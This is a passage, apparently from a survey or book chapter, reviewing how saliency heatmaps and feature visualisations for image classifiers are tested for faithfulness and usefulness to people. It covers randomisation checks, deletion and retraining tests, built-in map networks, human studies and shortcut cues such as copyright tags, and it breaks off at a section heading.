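TEXTER came first for both networks, but its lead over randomly chosen descriptions was small, especially for ResNet-50. One reason may be that the language models wrote the descriptions for classes predicted in the image, so even a random one often refers to the right object. Yamauchi and colleagues add that the test can't distinguish descriptions of the same region. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels, so the result would be similar whether the network had used the animal's shape or its stripes.

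## Do heatmaps reflect the network they are meant to explain?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks abrupt changes of brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, so its output can't explain how a network classified the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this output looks strikingly like some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline could take either the heatmap or the edge detector's output for an explanation.

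Researchers test whether heatmaps behave as faithful ones should, for example by checking whether a heatmap changes when the network changes. They use these indirect tests because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary network and photograph.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Inception-v3 with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the last layer and ending with a completely random network. At each stage they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

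A second test used a network trained on small pictures of digits and clothing whose labels had been shuffled. Training continued until the network reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps seemed not to change at all, no matter how many layers were randomised. This was partly due to a software bug, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the heatmaps identical when the early layers changed. But in their own tests, the guided backpropagation heatmap still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which determines the class scores.

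With integrated gradients, and with the simpler method of multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages. However, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the heatmap. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0.1 and 0.9. With gradients of 2, −1 and 1, the products are 0, −0.1 and 0.9. With random gradients of −1, 2 and −2, they are 0, 0.2 and −1.8. The signs of the second and third products have flipped, but the third is still the largest in magnitude and the first is still zero, so a heatmap that ignores signs would look much the same.

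### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* analyses networks with random weights to explain why guided backpropagation fails. For example, suppose a network applies four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), to a patch of two pixels, (1, 0). Each filter has two copies, one with a weight of +1 to the class score and one with a weight of −1. The first two filters output 1 on this patch. The other two output −1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

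The gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the class score. The copies cancel, giving (0, 0). The deconvnet adds up every filter with a positive weight, active or not, and also gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation adds up only the active filters with a positive weight, giving (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness.

Real random weights don't cancel exactly, so the gradient and the deconvnet produce noise. Guided backpropagation, however, approximately redraws the whole image whichever class the researcher chooses, if the layer has enough filters. For filters of 3×3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error small. With max-pooling, the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the pooling switches usually point to positions where a filter was active.

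Training makes the copy of the image incomplete, because trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Which patches are missing has little to do with the class. In VGG-16, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. The researchers also made an almost invisible change to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but barely affected the guided backpropagation picture.

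### How relevance rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0. This rule passes relevance down only in positive shares, and each layer mixes those shares further. For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second passes them 0.4 and 0.6 of its own. The table shows how relevance moves down the layers from two opposite starting points.

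| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first neuron | All relevance starts at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started, because a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same output. The heatmap then depends on the photograph and the early layers. The later layers can change only its overall strength, and that change disappears when software rescales the brightness.

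On VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 had the same problem. With α = 5 and β = 4, the problem was milder on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. Of the methods Sixt and colleagues tested that replace the gradient with their own rule, only DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference image, and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as it passes them back through the network. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's heatmaps also stopped depending on the later layers.

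The usual remedy is to use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the layers below them, but this helps only partly. On VGG-16, it let the later layers make one area of the heatmap brighter than another, but the details within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory for guided backpropagation and the relevance rules, with milder assumptions, and reports that this theory predicts their behaviour better than the earlier explanations.

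### Objections to the randomisation tests

A heatmap may stay the same when a network's weights are randomised because the correct heatmap has barely changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even a random network will respond mainly to the digit, so its heatmap resembles the correct one for a trained network.

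Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which heatmaps from a trained network should differ from those of a random one. In one task, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes, in this case the espresso. They continued training a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

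This shows that guided backpropagation depends on training, but not that it can distinguish between classes. The baboon never determined a label in this task, so the convolutional layers could learn to ignore it. Guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out of the heatmap for every class, as the theory of partial redrawing predicts. A stricter test would keep the network fixed and compare the heatmaps for two classes that are both in the image and both possible labels.

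Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure change. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two heatmaps patch by patch. One of its factors is approximately

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches and σ_AB is their covariance. For identical patches this is 1. For two patches of random noise the covariance is about 0, and so is the factor. A method that produces pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same flaw.

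Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that surface dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If activations of 10 and 1 are multiplied by random weights from the same normal distribution, the smaller one makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In a ResNet, the skip connections also carry the signal past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't have changed completely.

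They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it roughly this way, to show that the maps built into its own network change when the weights do.

Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation, which do badly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. Some of these researchers had helped invent relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome. The removal and randomisation results are compatible in any case, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a method that highlights that object whatever the class will find regions that matter. Its insensitivity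 to class would appear only in photographs with several objects.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

A deletion curve plots the class probability as researchers remove pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, highest first. If the heatmap is right, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. Suppose the probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.3. A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, with an area of about 0.63. Insertion curves start from an empty image and add the pixels back in the same order, so a large area is better.

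The two tests can give different results for the same heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, including how far the output falls after removing the top features and how far it falls after keeping only those features. In the earlier example of a network that recognises a cat by either its ears or its whiskers, a heatmap that highlights only the ears gets the worst possible result on the first measure and a perfect one on the second. Another measure checks whether the shares add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients passes it automatically, so passing does not show whether the right pixels received the credit.

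The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, as they do for every method that covers parts of an image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this choice heavily affects how attribution methods rank on deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) deals with this by averaging its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. The average is less arbitrary than any one replacement, but it can hide the fact that a method ranks high with black and low with blur.

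### Retraining after the removal

A common objection to deletion curves is that the network never saw such damaged images in training. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 to address this. They removed the same share of top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network had been trained on images with missing pixels, any loss of accuracy had to come from lost information.

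Removing pixels at random served as the baseline, and it lowered accuracy surprisingly little. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on intact images. Removing the pixels that a useful method ranks highest should lower accuracy further. As Sixt and colleagues note, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than the random ranking. The plain gradient was no better than random. The clear exceptions were two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance.

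ROAR tests a new network, not the one that produced the heatmaps, so these results count against the heatmaps less than they seem to. If the original network relied on a bird's beak but the new one can do equally well with the feet, removing the beak does not lower accuracy, even though the heatmap was right. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the class. Removing exactly the bird leaves a bird-shaped gap, which the new network can learn to recognise. Yao Rong and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and proposed filling the gaps in a way that makes their shape harder to detect.

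Integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if the comparison includes the signs of the pixel scores, and guided backpropagation fails it, but both do poorly on ROAR. A heatmap can therefore depend on the network it is meant to explain and still rank the pixels badly.

### Images with a known answer

Researchers can design images that give them a better idea of what a correct heatmap would show. The grid pointing game, from 2021 work by Moritz Böhle and colleagues, arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and measures what share of the positive credit for one class falls in that class's cell. A uniform heatmap scores 25% in a 2×2 grid.

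However, the network may really have used the other cells. A photograph of water could raise the score for "boat", and the game would then penalise a correct heatmap. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) faces a similar difficulty with networks that label every pixel. Its benchmark measures, among other things, how much credit falls outside the target object. It adds a deletion test, which can show whether the network's confidence depends on the pixels with the most credit.

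In 2022, Sukrut Rao and colleagues removed the uncertainty by changing the network so that each class score was connected to only one cell. Any credit given to another cell must then be wrong. Grad-CAM can make this mistake because it averages a unit's gradients over all positions, which can give credit to cells that have no connection to the class score.

Synthetic images offer the same certainty without unusual connections. In CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about drawn scenes of simple objects, so the question determines which objects matter. Yona and Greenfeld placed a rectangle or a circle beside a handwritten digit in some images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Each network was 99% accurate, and in the paper's examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each. But controlling the evidence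 more tightly makes the task less like classifying ordinary photographs, where many cues overlap and the network could use any of them.

### What shares of a score cannot reveal

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some attribution methods can't be used to answer certain questions reliably. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness means that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. The linearity property means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both.

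A network with one input, x, shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, where the output is 0, and the actual input is x = 2, where the output is 1. Completeness then requires the input's share to be 1 − 0 = 1. But the output may have risen steadily from 0 to 1, or it may have risen to 3 at x = 1 and be falling at x = 2. The share is the same in both cases, even though a slight increase in the input would raise the output in the first and lower it in the second.

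Linearity extends this to many inputs, since researchers can vary one input's function and leave the rest unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the network could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that bend like this near the image. Under these assumptions, anyone who uses the shares to predict whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

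The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which lack completeness. It also doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like the awkward functions in its proof, and the same question is open for the corresponding theorem on feature visualisation. It doesn't undermine the original purpose of the methods it covers, since a share of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline. The practical lesson is to decide what one wants to know and test it directly, for example by brightening a pixel and running the network again to see the effect.

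### Networks with a built-in map

Researchers can build a network that computes a heatmap as part of classifying an image, instead of explaining an ordinary network afterwards. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, score small patches of a photograph separately and average the class scores. With patches of 33×33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50. The heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the class score, and each value depends only on the pixels in that patch, unlike in class activation maps. But the network can't use the arrangement of distant parts, and its processing within each patch is as opaque as that of any other deep network.

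ProtoPNet, by Chaofan Chen and colleagues (2019), compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. For example, a bird's score for the class "clay-coloured sparrow" might rise because its head resembles the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training image. On a dataset of bird species, accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than for the same networks without prototypes. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the network's similarity scores, which it computes from activations, can differ from people's judgements of how similar the pictures look. For instance, JPEG compression that people barely notice can change the scores.

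B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change what each filter computes. For a filter of norm 1 and an input x at an angle θ to it, the output is

‖x‖ · cos θ · |cos θ|^(B−1).

A B-cos filter with B = 1 is an ordinary filter. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the filter's weights gives a quarter of the maximum output instead of half, so training favours filters that closely match the patterns they respond to. Böhle and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of standard networks. For any one image, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, and each term is a pixel's contribution. But the weights change with the image, so the contributions don't predict what the network would do if somebody covered part of the image.

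In March 2026, Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, described a network that keeps each channel's meaning roughly constant from layer to layer. Layer L computes

X_L = ReLU[(1 − 1/L) X_{L−1} + (1/L) tanh(F(X_{L−1}))].

Tanh limits the new term to between −1 and 1, so an activation of 0.5 entering layer 10 becomes 0.45 plus or minus at most 0.1. At the end, each class has about six feature maps of its own, and its score is their average. Averaging a class's maps position by position gives exactly its Grad-CAM heatmap. Because no weights follow these maps, the heatmap in this network also divides the class score exactly among positions.

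| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-aligned, simple training | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-18, simple training | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 94.5% | 78.1% | 83.0% |

The network scores one to two percentage points below the best ResNet on each dataset. Farvardin and Chapman didn't train it with the standard settings, and doing so might narrow the gap.

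Its maps can't show evidence against a class, because the last activations are never negative. As with class activation maps, the division is exact only among positions in the last layer. Farvardin and Chapman also ran a pixel-removal test, in which all the methods did better than random removal. RISE and a sliding square did best when few pixels were removed, but the built-in map caught up as more were removed. Their description of this test is inconsistent. They say they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, but they count high remaining accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if they removed the lowest-ranked first.

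## Do these pictures help people understand a network?

A heatmap can pass the tests in the previous section and still not help the person looking at it. Researchers test whether a picture helps by showing it to people and asking them a question with a known answer about the network. The question is about a single unit in some experiments and about a classification in others.

### Matching photographs to a unit

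*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 feature visualisation method.

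Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't, and units hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

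This comparison may favour photographs as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of an explanation is to show how units behave on photographs. That is a good practical reason to prefer photographs, but it doesn't rebut the main argument for synthetic images, that they isolate the cause of an activation. A photograph of a dog shows eyes, fur and a nose together, while a synthetic image might show only the eyes.

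### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should reject the copy with the eyes covered.

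The 323 crowd workers were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% with synthetic ones. They did about as well with photographs (66% to 67%) and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%, only about four points lower than the workers scored with the synthetic images. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only one to six points better than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

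The square covers about a sixth of the image, so it often can't hide an eye without hiding much of the face. This limits how much knowing precisely what a unit responds to can help, so pictures that isolate small features may be more useful than the results suggest. The study also tested only InceptionV1.

### Newer networks are not easier to interpret

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same photograph-matching task to compare nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and about 30 people judged each of 767 units.

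People shown photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were harder. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, didn't predict how well people understood its units from photographs. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one.

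These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the test images were the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. The researchers repeated the task with less extreme test images for two versions of ResNet-50. Even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates a unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes often became hard to interpret with less extreme images. This fits the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues, which shows that a unit's extremes don't determine its response to other images.

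### Finding the answer by elimination

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues showed that even the easy scores are partly misleading. Participants in the matching task also see images that activate the unit weakly. If those images show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, a participant can reject that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000. These images reveal little about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 scored 53.6%.

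In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. The two are nearly level, however, when each gain is measured as a share of the points available above the baseline: 58% of 40 points for ResNet-50 and 57% of 46.4 for ViT-B/32. The control experiment did not cover the other seven networks, but it shows that raw scores on this task are an unreliable way to rank networks.

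Elimination can't account for the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, some trials showed only one strongly activating image and no weak ones. Participants still answered correctly more often with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (64%).

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the matching task. They used DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that its developers had fitted to human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of reference images E. The strongly activating test image is q₊ and the weakly activating one is q₋, and E₊ and E₋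 are the corresponding references. Then

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋),

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋),

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The constant α was fitted to human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 study. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

The score correlated with human results at 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and at 0.98 for averages over whole networks. The researchers used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. When 236 people tried the task, they did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the score tended to be lower for networks that classified more accurately.

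Because the score is modelled on the matching task, it also rises when the correct image can be found by elimination. Suppose both test images have a similarity of 0.3 to the strongly activating references, so these references don't help tell them apart. If the similarities to the weakly activating references are 0.3 for q₊ and 0.5 for q₋, then Δ₊ is 0 and Δ₋ is −0.2. With α = 5, p is 0.73, although nothing in the calculation indicates what activates the unit.

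The score can also miss a meaning that people would recognise in images that don't look alike. Because it uses extreme images, a high score doesn't show that anyone could predict the unit's ordinary behaviour. Training a network to maximise the score might therefore produce units whose top images look alike without making the network easier to understand.

SemanticLens, the tool for searching a network's units, scores units automatically, without the matching task. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), one score measures how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and another measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. These scores still depend on which examples represent the unit.

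### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. For each of many feature directions found by sparse autoencoders, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and RISE heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described it in words.

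The click score depends on p, the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on m, the share of pixels below the heatmap's average value:

score = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If m is 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75 and one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but somebody who clicked at random would average 0.4 when m is 0.7.

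CLIP measured how well each person's description of a feature fitted the image regions where that feature was most active. Unrelated pairs of descriptions and regions averaged 0.19. A language network measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

The main study covered six vision transformers and no convolutional networks, and its results come from 377 participants. Two of the networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are trained on large general datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The table gives the median click score (out of 100), the median description score and the average confidence.

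| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, scored with RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Clicks, scored with another heatmap method | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Fit of descriptions to images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
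| Confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks and descriptions, but the size of the gap is less certain. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model on clicks shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4 when the correct answers come from a different heatmap method. The features also came from ImageNet photographs and were the most important for telling ImageNet classes apart, which may favour networks trained on similar labels.

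Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks). Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship with accuracy on ImageNet, but six networks are too few to rule one out.

### Judging whether a classifier is right

Someone who uses a classifier may care less about its units than about whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to decide whether the label that a ResNet-34 had assigned to a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence in it. Some people also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

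| Additional picture | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from a search for the most important region | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet, where similar photographs helped more. On dog breeds, similar photographs and one kind of heatmap significantly lowered people's scores. Two thirds of the images in the full set had wrong labels, many because the researchers had altered them to fool the network. A person who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

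The results look better for heatmaps when the altered images are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold, with no human involved, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But people shown the heatmap made without the classifier also beat the threshold by at least about six points. Some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about the network.

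Nguyen and colleagues also checked three common automatic tests of heatmaps, all based on whether the bright area overlaps a box drawn around the object. These tests poorly predicted how well people did with the heatmaps.

### Confidence without accuracy

*HIVE* (2021), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, found that explanations led people to trust a classifier's predictions even when these were wrong. The explanations were also not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The studies had nearly 1,000 participants and tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

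*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people's opinions differ widely. It also points out that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so participants didn't see the process the classifier follows. These objections apply mainly to the prototype methods, not to Grad-CAM.

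People's confidence is an equally unreliable guide to how well they understand features. In the study of six transformers, people were most confident when they described features from DINOv2, although that network came last on clicks and on agreement between descriptions. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, however, people were both more confident and more often right with photographs. But those participants received the correct answer after every trial, which most users of a visualisation never do.

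### How far the task decides the result

All the experiments on units found that synthetic images are informative, but none found them more informative than photographs. How much either kind helps depends on the task. People did ten points better with photographs when matching extreme images to a unit, but no better when predicting the effect of covering a patch.

How well people judge a network's classifications also depends on what they already know. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people did better on ImageNet than on dog breeds because about half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of them familiar. People who recognise a teapot can reject a wrong label with or without a heatmap. If they can't tell two terriers apart, they learn little from a heatmap that highlights the dog's head.

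In 2022, Julien Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people predict a classifier's answers. The benefit varied widely across three scenarios, and the heatmaps didn't help in the one based on ImageNet. Heatmaps mainly show location, so they are more likely to help when the network relies on something in an unexpected place.

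## What faults has visualisation found in image classifiers?

Some image classifiers rely on unintended cues, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that researchers call these classifiers "Clever Hans", after a horse that became famous in the early 1900s because he seemed to understand spoken questions. He was reading the questioner's face, and couldn't answer when he didn't see it. An ordinary accuracy test rarely exposes this fault, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cues. Heatmaps have pointed to several such cues, but further experiments were needed to confirm them.

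### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older system that feeds a summary of hand-designed measurements of small image patches to a linear classifier. They were almost equally good at ranking horse photographs above the rest, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

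Layer-wise relevance propagation produced a heatmap for each classifier. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's was brightest over a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the benchmark.

When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

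The famous fault was in the Fisher vector classifier, not the convolutional network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network avoided it because it had already learned filters for similar animals, such as zebras, from ImageNet. The Fisher vector classifier also summarises several areas of the image separately, so it can easily learn that one corner matters. It similarly recognised boats by the water, so a boat that hid part of the water counted against the class "boat".

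### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps of a class:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid, such as 20×20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Estimate from the links how many separate groups there are, and look at examples from each.

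Step 4 uses the matrix

L = D − W,

where W lists the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D has each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large gap after the second value still indicates two groups. (The researchers used a normalised version of L.)

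SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One showed horses with riders and another showed hurdles. The other two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

It also found a fault in the convolutional network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. In one small group of aeroplane photographs, the heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. The padding is often a plain blue strip when the aeroplane is in flight.

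To test whether the network used these strips, they padded the photographs in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it least. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. These tests are especially important because they measure the network's output directly, whereas the heatmaps used the relevance rule with α = 2 and β = 1 at every layer, a setting that Sixt and colleagues later found to be nearly insensitive to a network's later layers. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, and the researchers left the correction to future versions.

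SpRAy works best when a cue appears in the same place across images. It compares heatmaps position by position, so a tag in a different place in each photograph might not produce a group.

### X-rays that give away their hospital

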